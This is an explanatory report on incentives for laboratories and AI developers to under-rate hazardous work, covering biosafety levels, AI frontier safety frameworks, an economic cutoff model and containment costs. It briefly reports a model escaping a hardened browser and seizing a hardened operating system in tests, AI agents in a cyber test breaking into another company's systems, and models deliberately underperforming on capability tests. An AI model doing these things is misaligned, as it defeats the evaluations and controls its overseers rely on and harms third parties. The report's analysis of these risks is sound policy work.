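# Incentives for laboratories and AI developers to under-classify hazardous work

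## How laboratories and AI developers rate their own work

Laboratories that handle microbes and companies that build advanced AI systems both grade their work by how dangerous it is. Laboratories use biosafety levels (BSLs), four standards of containment. AI developers use frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for judging dangerous abilities in their models and matching safeguards to them. A higher grade brings stricter precautions, and the organisation that must take and pay for those precautions usually assigns the grade. This gives it a possible reason to rate low, though it may also have reasons to rate high, such as fear of an accident or of being caught under-rating.

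### Biosafety levels and risk groups

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define the US biosafety levels in their manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). The manual is guidance, but funders and regulators can make parts of it binding. Each level adds precautions to the one below.

| Level | Typical work | Example organism | Main precautions |
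|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | *Escherichia coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain | Basic hygiene, work on open benches |
| BSL-2 | Microbes of moderate hazard, usually treatable | *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections | Ventilated safety cabinet for procedures that throw droplets into the air |
| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which causes tuberculosis | Cabinet for all handling of infectious material, controlled inward airflow |
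| BSL-4 | Microbes that often kill and have few treatments | Ebola virus | Air-supplied body suits or fully sealed cabinets, isolated facility |

The step from BSL-2 to BSL-3 matters most in practice because much research could plausibly fall on either side of it. George Washington University's *Containment Feature Comparison*, which uses the manual's fifth edition, finds that daily working practices at the two levels differ surprisingly little, but the buildings differ a lot. A BSL-3 laboratory needs two self-closing doors in series, sealed windows, and a ventilation system that draws air inward and never recirculates it to the rest of the building. Someone must verify all this before work starts and again every year. So a laboratory cannot move from BSL-2 to BSL-3 just by being more careful. An intermediate arrangement, "BSL-2 with BSL-3 practices", gives staff extra protection but gives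 people outside the laboratory no extra protection unless a risk assessment specifically requires it.

Biologists also sort microbes into four risk groups, based on how ill they make a healthy adult, how they spread, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. A biosafety level describes the containment for a particular experiment. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which sets out a draft biosafety policy, calls the two "related but not equivalent", though the numbers often match and people sometimes talk as if they were one scale. Work with a Risk Group 3 microbe often takes place at BSL-3, but it may belong lower if the researchers have disabled the microbe so that it cannot replicate, or higher if they plan to do something unusually risky with it. Needles, large culture volumes and anything that creates an aerosol also add to the danger, so someone still has to judge the experiment even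 after everyone agrees on what the organism is.

### Who sets the level of an experiment

In the United States, the scientist who leads a project, called the principal investigator, usually assesses its risk first and proposes a containment level. The research institution's own review body, the institutional biosafety committee, then makes its own assessment and approves, changes or rejects the proposal. The standards come from federal documents, and NIH makes the decision for a small class of experiments.

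The main binding text is the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, first issued nearly 50 years ago. It applies to institutions that receive NIH money for such research, and it covers genetically engineered material. Experiments on unmodified microbes mostly fall outside it and are addressed by the BMBL, which is non-binding guidance. On August 19, 2026, NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, engineered or not. The policy would apply to any institution that receives NIH money, including to work there that NIH does not fund. It would not bind institutions without NIH money, although NIH encourages them to follow it. Comments closed on October 19. Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after the final text is published, so the old Guidelines still apply as of December 2026.

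The draft requires a committee to have at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects they work on or have a financial interest in. These rules make the committee a stronger check on individual scientists than on the institution, which appoints the members and may fill the remaining seats with its own staff. The draft also lets a committee delegate some lower-risk reviews, including those of most work with unmodified Risk Group 2 microbes, to one person or a small subgroup.

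Under the draft, a committee can require more containment than the rules do on its own authority, but it needs NIH's agreement to go below the usual level for a Risk Group 3 or 4 microbe, unless NIH has already approved the same kind of work at the lower level. Emerging or novel microbes also go to NIH if the BMBL gives neither a risk group nor a containment level for them. The committee can lower the level for Risk Group 2 microbes by itself. This should push mistakes toward caution where the stakes are highest. But it depends on correct labelling, because NIH has nothing to review if the investigator describes the microbe as milder than it is and the committee agrees.

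Besides physical containment, whose cost a later section covers, the biosafety level affects staffing and incident reporting. Under the draft, an institution working at BSL-3 or BSL-4 must appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories. It must also notify NIH within 24 hours of incidents at those levels, including equipment failures where the backup worked as intended. At every level, it must report suspected infections and releases that could endanger the community, but at BSL-2 it must report an exposure only if the exposure calls for treatment specific to the microbe. The institution would have to post its incident reports publicly in either case. Still, a project at BSL-2 would face noticeably less federal attention than the same project at BSL-3.

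### How an AI developer rates a model

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, borrowed from the biological scheme when it introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023. Biology has a shared federal manual, but each AI developer writes its own scale and applies it to its own models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which describe what a model must be able to do to earn that rating. A model reaches High in the biological and chemical category if it can meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full process of making such a threat without a human.

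OpenAI then runs every model the framework covers through automated tests with cut-off scores fixed beforehand. If the results leave doubt, the company can add what it calls deep dives, such as attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help, or studies by outside evaluators. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. OpenAI commits to testing a version that rarely refuses requests, equipped with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would seek the same setup. It also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

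The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The panel weighs the scores and other evidence, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a model warrants them and when they are available, so the framework does not guarantee a second rating by an outsider who would not bear the consequences of the result. There is some dispute about who does the internal work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

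A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before release, along with security controls to protect the model from theft. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before the company uses it internally on a large scale. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

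In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had not shown that it had, but as a precaution the company rated it Critical, tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. In further tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Only a small group of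 testers was to get the most advanced cyber functions at first, and OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but had not done so when Astra did. It instead described the safeguards it judged sufficient in separate announcements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. In that breach, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into another company's systems.

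Progress since then has been partial. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and said that a framework to codify them was still being developed. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to the 2025 framework by early December. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

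Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards as sets of technical and operational measures, and required a model that crossed a capability threshold to meet the next standard up. The company also committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February 2026, a full rewrite prompted partly by worries about competitors.

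Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, keeps ASLs as names for protections that already exist. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include automated filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. The policy has no list of ASL-4 controls for more capable future models. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" and now focuses on the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. The policy still uses capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer moves a model to a level whose protections Anthropic has defined in advance.

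Under this version, the rating appears in a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, discussing whether its models have crossed the thresholds. Staff experts write the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside review becomes compulsory when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report also leaves out important information. Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies judge whether each condition is met. A low self-assigned rating could therefore also prevent the compulsory outside review, though the Trust can ask for a review at any time.

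### Two senses of a wrong rating

Under-classification means giving work a lower level than the correct one, and over-classification means giving it a higher one. The correct level can mean the one the written rule requires or the one that fits the true hazard, and these sometimes differ.

Under the influenza provisions in NIH's draft, the required containment level can differ from the level the hazard warrants. The draft requires enhanced BSL-3, a stricter form of BSL-3, for any influenza virus containing genes from the dangerous H5N1 bird flu lineage. Suppose a laboratory moves a single H5N1 gene into a weakened strain, and good animal studies show that the result is no more dangerous than the weakened strain was. A committee that approves the work at BSL-2 without asking NIH has under-classified it according to the rule, though it may have judged the hazard about right. If the committee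 instead insists on enhanced BSL-3, it follows the rule but over-classifies the work relative to its hazard.

The rule can also be too lax. Except for H5N1 and two historical pandemic strains, the draft bases the minimum level for a mixed influenza virus on the risk group of the parent that supplied most of its eight gene segments. If the dangerous trait came from a segment supplied by another parent, the minimum would not reflect it. The draft tells committees to consider how combined sequences might act together, so a careful committee would set a higher level. But a committee that stopped at the minimum could satisfy the influenza rule and still under-classify the virus.

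The first sense is harder to apply to AI models because the developer writes the rule and words it loosely. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but doesn't define "many". The second sense is also hard to apply because nobody can observe a model's full ability directly. If testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, a model can score below the cut-offs and correctly receive the lower rating under the rules, only for the ability to be discovered later. The precautionary rating of Astra carried the opposite risk. If later tests had not supported the rating, OpenAI would have held the model for some weeks at a higher level than its abilities warranted, while still following its framework, which calls for extreme caution with models approaching Critical.

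Neither sense depends on motive. A committee with nothing to gain can misjudge an unfamiliar virus, and a low rating may be correct even if the developer was looking for an excuse to give it.

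## When the lower level is the cheaper choice: a simple model

An organisation that stands to gain from a low rating weighs a certain saving against an uncertain loss. Economists describe this kind of choice with a simple inequality. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) start from a person who commits a harmful act whenever the benefit is at least the probability of punishment times the size of the punishment. For ratings, the inequality needs another term, because a laboratory or AI developer often does not know whether its work is dangerous enough to need the higher level.

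### Two cutoffs

Suppose an organisation must choose between two levels, and define:

- K, the extra cost of the higher level
- B, any benefit the higher level brings the organisation, such as customers who value safety
- q, the probability, given what the organisation knows, that the hazard calls for the higher level
- d, the chance that someone exposes a low rating if the work did belong higher
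- S, what exposure would then cost the organisation in fines, damages, lost funding or lost business

Choosing the lower level saves K − B for certain. It costs S only if the work belonged higher and someone finds out, so the expected loss is q·d·S. An organisation that cares only about its own costs picks the lower level when

K − B > q·d·S.

Dividing both sides by d·S gives a cutoff, q* = (K − B)/(d·S). Work whose q is below the cutoff gets the lower level, and work whose q is above it gets the higher one.

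Society has a different cutoff because it bears the harm from the disaster. Let H be the disaster's cost and h the chance that the higher level prevents it when the work belongs at that level. The higher level is worth paying for when q·h·H exceeds K, so society's cutoff for q is K/(h·H). S drops out because a fine transfers money without undoing any harm. B drops out if we assume it comes at someone else's expense, like a contract won from a rival.

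An invented example shows how the organisation's cutoff can differ from society's. The higher level costs an extra $1 million and brings the organisation no benefit. If the organisation rates dangerous work too low, it has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $50 million. The average cost of that mistake is therefore $2.5 million, and the organisation's cutoff is 1/2.5, or 0.4. For society, using the higher level for dangerous work has a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a $10 billion disaster. That is worth $10 million on average, so society's cutoff is 1/10, or 0.1.

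If a project has a 20% chance of belonging at the higher level (q = 0.2), the organisation compares a saving of $1 million with an expected loss of $0.5 million and rates the project low. The expected harm to society is $2 million, which exceeds the saving, so the higher rating would be better for society. The organisation under-classifies every project with q between 0.1 and 0.4 for the same reason.

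If inspections improve until the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected loss from rating dangerous work too low rises to $25 million and the organisation's cutoff falls to 0.04. Projects between 0.04 and 0.1 now get the higher level even though the protection is worth less than it costs. The organisation over-classifies these projects out of the same self-interest. The table shows the effect of changing one starting value at a time.

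| Change to the invented example | Organisation's cutoff | Society's cutoff | Which work gets the wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | q from 0.10 to 0.40, too low |
| d rises to 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | q from 0.04 to 0.10, too high |
| K doubles to $2 million | 0.80 | 0.20 | q from 0.20 to 0.80, too low |
| B rises to $0.9 million | 0.04 | 0.10 | q from 0.04 to 0.10, too high |
| h falls to 0.0001 | 0.40 | 1.00 | q from 0.40 to 1.00, too high |

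When B is zero, the direction of the error depends only on whether d·S is smaller or larger than h·H. K appears in both cutoffs, so raising it widens the gap between them but does not change the direction. An expensive higher level therefore does not by itself show that ratings err low. In the example, raising K makes an existing error worse until K reaches $2.5 million. Above that, the organisation rates low even when it is certain that the work is dangerous.

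The direction of the error also depends on numbers that nobody knows well. With the other starting values fixed, the error changes direction when h drops below 0.00025, a quarter of the assumed figure. Two people whose estimates of the chance of a disaster differ tenfold could therefore disagree about which way the same laboratory errs.

Society's cutoff is well below one half, so a good rating system will often look too cautious in hindsight. A project with a q of 0.15 should get the higher level, even though the lower level would be enough in 85 cases out of 100. A precautionary rating can still have been the right decision if it later proves unnecessary, as OpenAI's rating of Astra might have.

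B is likely to be largest when customers are the ones at risk. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another firm's AI model. These companies have their own safety-related costs, so the provider can charge them more for access to a safer model. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of accidents and finds that markets encourage care more when the likely victims are customers than when they are strangers. If rival products are close substitutes, firms may spend too much on safety to win each other's customers. The victims of an escaped virus, or of a weapon built with an AI model's help, would mostly be strangers, so B is probably smaller in the cases that matter most here.

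### When the organisation cannot pay

A penalty deters an organisation only up to the amount it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 and treats it as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than its assets. In the cutoff model, S can therefore never exceed the organisation's assets.

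If the organisation in the example has assets of $20 million and a 5% chance of exposure, its expected loss from rating dangerous work too low is at most $1 million. That equals the saving, so it rates low unless it is certain of the danger. Tripling the fine would not change this, but raising the chance of exposure to 50% would lower its cutoff to 0.1, where society wants it. This is a practical reason to distinguish injurers who escape being caught from injurers who are caught but cannot pay. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, earlier writers had conflated the two problems.

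Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence, where proper care removes all liability, than under strict liability, where care only makes an accident less likely. The cutoff model resembles negligence because choosing the higher level removes the risk of S. If a laboratory could still be sued for any escape from the higher level, that level would protect it less and the laboratory's cutoff would rise.

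Shavell discusses several remedies, including direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, liability for parent companies and compulsory insurance. Insurance makes an organisation pay a premium now for a loss it could never pay itself. But it encourages care only if the insurer can observe how careful the organisation is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured organisation may take less care than an uninsured one with its own assets at stake. An insurer could probably check a laboratory's airflow more easily than how hard a developer had searched for dangerous abilities. The law could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may undesirably exclude some smaller parties.

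Trout asked whether leading AI developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could feasibly cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many of the startups plausibly could not. It was unclear whether OpenAI could. It projected revenue growth from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025, but it was making large losses, and its investors might not have put in more money after a liability that large.

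Trout doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem, because the simple theory leaves out future profits and everything that is not money. A fast-growing developer may have far more to lose than its present assets. Trout works for an AI insurance underwriter and favours a carefully designed insurance mandate, but this conclusion departs from Trout's earlier work, which treated inability to pay as the main distortion.

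### How hard to look

So far q has been fixed, but in practice the organisation influences it by deciding how much to investigate. A laboratory can run more animal studies, and a developer can put more effort into elicitation. Even a thorough investigation may be inconclusive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests cannot rule out that an AI system has a given harmful ability.

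At the starting values, a test that settled whether the project with a q of 0.2 needs the higher level would be worth less to the organisation than to society. Without the test, the organisation rates the project low and expects to lose $0.5 million. With it, the organisation pays for the higher level only in the one case in five that needs it, which costs $0.2 million on average, so the test is worth $0.3 million to the organisation. Society would choose the higher level without the test, at a cost of $1 million, so the test is worth $0.8 million to society. If the test costs $0.5 million, the organisation will not run it, even though society would benefit.

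If the higher level is more expensive, the organisation can save money by not finding out whether its work is dangerous. Suppose K is $3 million and a rule obliges the organisation to adopt the higher level if it finds danger. Testing then leads to a $3 million bill in one case in five, or $0.6 million on average, while not testing costs $0.5 million. The organisation would turn down even a free test, although the result would be worth $1.4 million to society.

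Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a similar result for firms that sell risky products. A firm that must publish whatever it learns has less reason to investigate than one that can withhold bad findings. Compulsory disclosure therefore tells consumers more of what firms know but leads firms to learn less, and either effect can be larger. In their model, this conflict disappears if the firm must pay for all harm regardless of how careful it was, because consumers then expect full compensation and stop caring about the risk. That solution would work less well for a disaster too large for the firm to pay for.

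Pollution law has the same difficulty. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) examines the argument that firms inspect themselves too little because they fear that regulators will use the findings against them. It proposes making the fine depend on how hard the firm had looked. Applied to ratings, an organisation that missed a danger after a serious search would face a smaller S than one that had barely tested. Regulators would need good records of the search and a way to tell a serious effort from a large but badly designed one.

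### Reduced penalties for owning up

If an organisation later discovers that it rated work too low, keeping quiet costs it $2.5 million on average in the example, so it will come forward only if the penalty for doing so is no higher. The full $50 million penalty would therefore have to be cut by 95%, and halving it would bring no one forward. If coming forward also means paying the $1 million for the higher level, the penalty has to fall to $1.5 million.

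Kaplow and Shavell show that a discount for confessing need not weaken deterrence. If the penalty for confessing equals the expected penalty for staying silent, people commit the same acts as before, but the authorities no longer have to investigate those who confess. Early confession can also limit the damage, which could matter a great deal if a dangerous experiment is still running.

They observe that real discounts are often too small to induce confession. Some offenders also underestimate their chance of being caught, and some know that it is low. Others do not realise they have broken a rule, for example because they do not know that a chemical they use is a regulated toxic substance. No discount would induce a committee to confess if it sincerely believes its low rating is correct.

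Discounts can also be too generous. With full immunity, an organisation could under-classify its work, keep the savings, and confess only when exposure looked likely. Guerrero and Innes used industry data from 1989 to 2003 to study US state laws that rewarded firms for auditing themselves and reporting their own environmental violations. Limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. This fits the theory reasonably well, although states that chose different laws may also have differed in other ways.

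Leniency for self-reporting may also bring in mostly minor violations. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, assessed such a policy at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Firms mostly reported violations that were minor compared with those the agency found in its own inspections. They may have been hiding the serious ones, or self-audits may be better at catching small faults. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar safe harbour, with lower penalties or immunity for developers that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and fix it. The safe harbour excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases, which guards against abuse but may leave out the most dangerous under-ratings.

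### Telling noise from incentive

Even an honest committee that uses society's cutoff will over-classify some projects and under-classify others, because it will sometimes judge q too high and sometimes too low. The two kinds of error need not be equally common. If 900 projects belong at the lower level and 100 at the higher, and the committee gets 10% of each group wrong, it will over-classify 90 projects and under-classify only 10. The committee would seem biased towards caution from these counts alone, even though its error rate is the same for both groups.

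Errors that mostly run in one direction do not prove a motive either. Weak elicitation misses abilities that a model has but seldom shows ones that it lacks, so honest AI testing probably tends to underestimate abilities. The model can add to this by deliberately underperforming on tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people often think of such underperformance as something a developer would arrange, but that researchers have also seen it originate with the model.

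In Kaplow and Shavell's model, inspectors weaken deterrence when they miss offenders. False accusations also weaken it, because people who obey the law may be punished anyway. If inspectors miss 20% of offenders and wrongly condemn 10% of the innocent, the deterrent falls by 30%. With hazard ratings, however, an organisation can avoid any accusation of rating too low by rating high, so false accusations would push ratings up.

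Errors that vary with the financial gain from under-classifying would be better evidence of an incentive. For equally hazardous work, under-classification should be more common where the higher level costs more, and rarer where it is likely to be discovered. If the rating depends on a score, scores should cluster just short of the threshold for the higher level. If the incentive changes while the work stays the same, the errors should change too.

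A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found the last two patterns. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that auditors put 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, whereas faulty instruments would have scattered them on both sides. When the researchers changed this arrangement for some plants to give auditors a reason to be accurate, the auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their emissions.

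Biosafety and AI ratings are harder to test this way. The study could compare reports with actual emissions, but no instrument measures the true hazard of an experiment or the full ability of a model. Biosafety levels seldom rest on a single score, so researchers usually can't look for scores clustered just below a threshold, though they might find such clusters where AI developers use threshold scores. An external check helps, but the checker has incentives too. A checker who would be blamed for missing a danger and pays nothing towards the higher level has a cutoff of zero and would rate almost everything high, so if the checker and the organisation disagree, either could be wrong.

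### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an organisation makes decisions as a single rational person, but in practice ratings depend on several people with their own motives. Professional norms may stop a scientist or engineer from signing a rating they believe is too low, however much it would save. Laboratory staff also have reason to protect their own health, since a dangerous microbe is likely to infect them first. Both motives would push ratings up even if d were zero. Self-protection is probably a weaker motive in AI development, where much of the harm from misuse would fall on outsiders. Individual motives can also push ratings down if the person proposing the level suffers most from the delay and the institution would pay the fine.

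The model also assumes that K is the same for society as for the organisation. A safety delay that sends a sale to a rival may be expensive for the developer but cost society very little. If only $0.4 million of the example's $1 million is a real social cost, society's cutoff drops from 0.1 to 0.04. The 50% chance of exposure that seemed to cause over-classification would then produce exactly the right ratings. Delay can also cost society more than it costs the organisation, for instance when it holds up a vaccine that would mostly benefit others. Society's cutoff would then rise, and a rating that looked too low might be right.

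## What a higher containment level costs a laboratory

The extra cost of a higher level, K in the model above, can range from a few dollars a day to the price of a new building. It depends mainly on whether the institution already has a suitable laboratory with room. Staff may also wait months for permission to enter, and get less done each day once inside.

### Finding or building the space

An institution without a BSL-3 suite has to build one, convert rooms it already owns or send the work elsewhere. Architects at the laboratory design firm Flad told Tradeline, a publisher on research buildings, that most of their BSL-3 renovations cover 2,000 to 5,000 square feet and that the cost per square foot can be "surprisingly high". Air handling causes much of the difficulty. The exhaust filters should sit very close to the laboratory, where few existing buildings have free space. The controls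 that keep air moving inward use fairly cheap parts but are expensive to design and test. A national centre costs far more. *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yeh, Tabynov and colleagues, 2021) puts the price of Kazakhstan's Central Reference Laboratory, which has BSL-2, BSL-3 and animal facilities, at $102 million.

Investigators can often rent part of an existing suite. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science charges $1.22 per square foot a month for BSL-2 space and $4.36 for BSL-3, according to its undated price list, *Rental Rates*. General-purpose laboratory space there costs $1.14, so nearly all of the increase comes between BSL-2 and BSL-3. Renting 500 square feet for three years would cost $21,960 at BSL-2 and $78,480 at BSL-3, a difference of $56,520.

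BSL-3 rents in Nebraska are similar. The monthly fees in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Pricing* work out to about $3.30 to $4.10 per square foot, but the centre also charges $1,050 to start a project and $10.50 per entry. A scientist who goes in twice a day, 20 days a month, adds $420 to a room fee of roughly $500. New York Medical College's *Biosafety Level-3 Laboratory (BSL-3)* lists a rate of $550 a day or $9,500 a month, plus $120 an hour for help with paperwork. The college charges $10,000 if a user contaminates the suite badly enough to require full decontamination.

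Kansas State University's Biosecurity Research Institute charges its own researchers $352 a day for a 531-square-foot BSL-3 laboratory, at 2023 prices and with routine support included. The fees in the university's *Schedule of Charges* work out to either 66 or 81 cents per square foot a day for both BSL-3 and BSL-2 rooms in the building. The BSL-2 rooms serve as support space and presumably share the building's overheads. To save money by working at BSL-2, a researcher would have to use an ordinary laboratory elsewhere.

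The extra charge can also be small. The July 2024 price list of the University of Tennessee Health Science Center (UTHSC), *FY25 Regional Biocontainment Laboratory (RBL) Services and Fees*, sets a daily charge for protective equipment and room use. Internal users pay $5.46 at BSL-2 and $10.75 at BSL-3. Commercial customers pay $59.72 at BSL-2, and $119.41 plus a facility fee of $67.54 at BSL-3. The table compares three years of use at constant prices.

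| Basis | BSL-2 | BSL-3 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIMS, 500 square feet | $21,960 | $78,480 | $56,520 |
| Kansas State University, 500 square feet at the lower rate, every day | about $363,000 | about $363,000 | about zero |
| UTHSC, one internal user, 250 days a year | $4,095 | $8,063 | $3,968 |
| UTHSC, one commercial user, 250 days a year | $44,790 | $140,213 | $95,423 |

The prices are a better guide to what an investigator pays than to what containment costs, because they cover different services and an institution can charge its own staff much less than the space costs to run.

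Animal housing adds to the cost, and even moving it up to BSL-2 can be expensive. NC State University's *Internal User Rates and Technical Service Charges* (2026) lists a small mouse cage at $0.65 a day and a BSL-2 cage at $2.49. In the University of Oklahoma's *FY27 Animal Care & Research Support Fee Schedule*, which took effect in July 2026, standard mouse housing costs $1.19 a day and BSL-3 animal housing costs $6.87. UTHSC, by contrast, charges internal users $1.33 for a mouse cage at either BSL-2 or BSL-3. At Kansas State, setting up and cleaning a BSL-3 animal room adds between $5,684 and $9,653. An investigator who cancels there with less than 21 days' notice can owe up to half the project's cost.

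BSL-4 space is scarce, but academics can sometimes buy access by the day. The European Virus Archive's *Access to BSL-4 laboratory* offers eight working hours at a Hamburg institute for €1,000. The fee includes training, protective equipment and supervision, but not the visitor's salary, travel or accommodation. It is about twice New York Medical College's daily rate for BSL-3.

### Keeping it running

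A BSL-3 laboratory costs money even when nobody is using it. Pastorino, de Lamballerie and Charrel (2017), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Containment Level 3 Laboratories*, explain that the minimum airflow has to run permanently. The yearly checks, which include certifying the air filters, cost money too.

Yeh and colleagues cite an industry estimate that maintaining a high-containment laboratory costs 10–15% of its construction price each year. At that rate, total maintenance spending exceeds the construction price after about seven to ten years. They put maintenance of the Kazakh laboratory at $10–15 million a year, but this figure seems to come from applying the same percentages to its $102 million price, so it may not be independent evidence.

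Tradeline's *Benchmarking Operational Costs at Containment Facilities* (2012) reports a survey of eight sites in Europe, North America and Australia. After adjusting for wages, energy prices, climate and other differences, the surveyors estimated running costs of $29 per square foot at BSL-2, close to $90 at BSL-3 and $228 at BSL-4, apparently per year. For 500 square feet over three years, BSL-3 would cost about $91,500 more than BSL-2, well above the difference in rent at VIMS. The figures are 14 years old and come from large specialist sites, but BSL-3 costs about three times as much as BSL-2 in the survey, not far from the ratio of 3.6 in the Virginia rents.

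Paul Langevin, an engineer who worked on the survey, thought the industry had been overbuilding containment facilities for 20 years. He suggested savings such as fewer air changes where the risk allowed. If he is right, part of K goes to features that add little protection, and a laboratory that resists a higher level may be objecting to those features.

Because much of the expense is fixed, adding a project to a suite with spare room costs little. An institution with an empty BSL-3 suite therefore has some reason to welcome BSL-3 work. Once the suite is full, the next project has to wait or go elsewhere.

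MRIGlobal, a non-profit research organisation in Kansas City where Yeh works, ran short of BSL-3 capacity during the COVID-19 pandemic. After a risk assessment, it upgraded a BSL-2 room with inward airflow, respirators and a changing area, and moved work with low concentrations of the virus there. Work with high concentrations stayed at BSL-3. The move doubled the number of safety cabinets available for work with the virus. The decision may well have been sound, but it was prompted by a shortage of space, not by any reduction in the hazard of the low-concentration work.

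Some institutions build rooms that can switch between BSL-3 and a lower level. In Building Design+Construction's *BSL conversions*, Flad argues that such rooms cost more to run only when they operate at BSL-3. Switching up requires testing and recertification, and switching back requires decontamination. Flad designs laboratories, so it has an interest in recommending these rooms, but they do address the main problem with a dedicated BSL-3 suite, which is paying for containment when nobody needs it.

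### Clearing and training staff

Staff who will work with the most dangerous microbes may wait longer for permission to enter the laboratory than the investigator waits for space in it. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) reports that medical and behavioural screening for an American BSL-4 laboratory generally takes one to two months, sometimes longer. A federal background investigation takes 3 to 24 months, depending on the clearance, the institution and the person's history.

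Training begins after the health screening and background check. Even if these ran at the same time, the wait before training would be three months to two years. The newcomer then studies biosafety, learns the layout of the facility and practises in an air-supplied suit. Next, the newcomer works under a mentor, first watching a technique, then assisting and finally performing it under supervision. Some institutions add a three-week course or require earlier experience at BSL-3. A committee and the laboratory director review the training record before the newcomer may work alone.

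In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said she got clearance for BSL-4 in about a month in 1998. By 2010, she said, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a BSL-3 laboratory and start training for BSL-4. That is a sixth to a quarter of a three-year grant, although new staff can do other work in the meantime. These figures are more than a decade old, and waits may have changed since.

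Training for ordinary BSL-3 work can be much quicker. Yeh and colleagues report that Taiwan requires at least 15 hours of biosafety and security training for new BSL-3 staff and a four-hour refresher each year. New York Medical College charges $350 for its initial classroom training.

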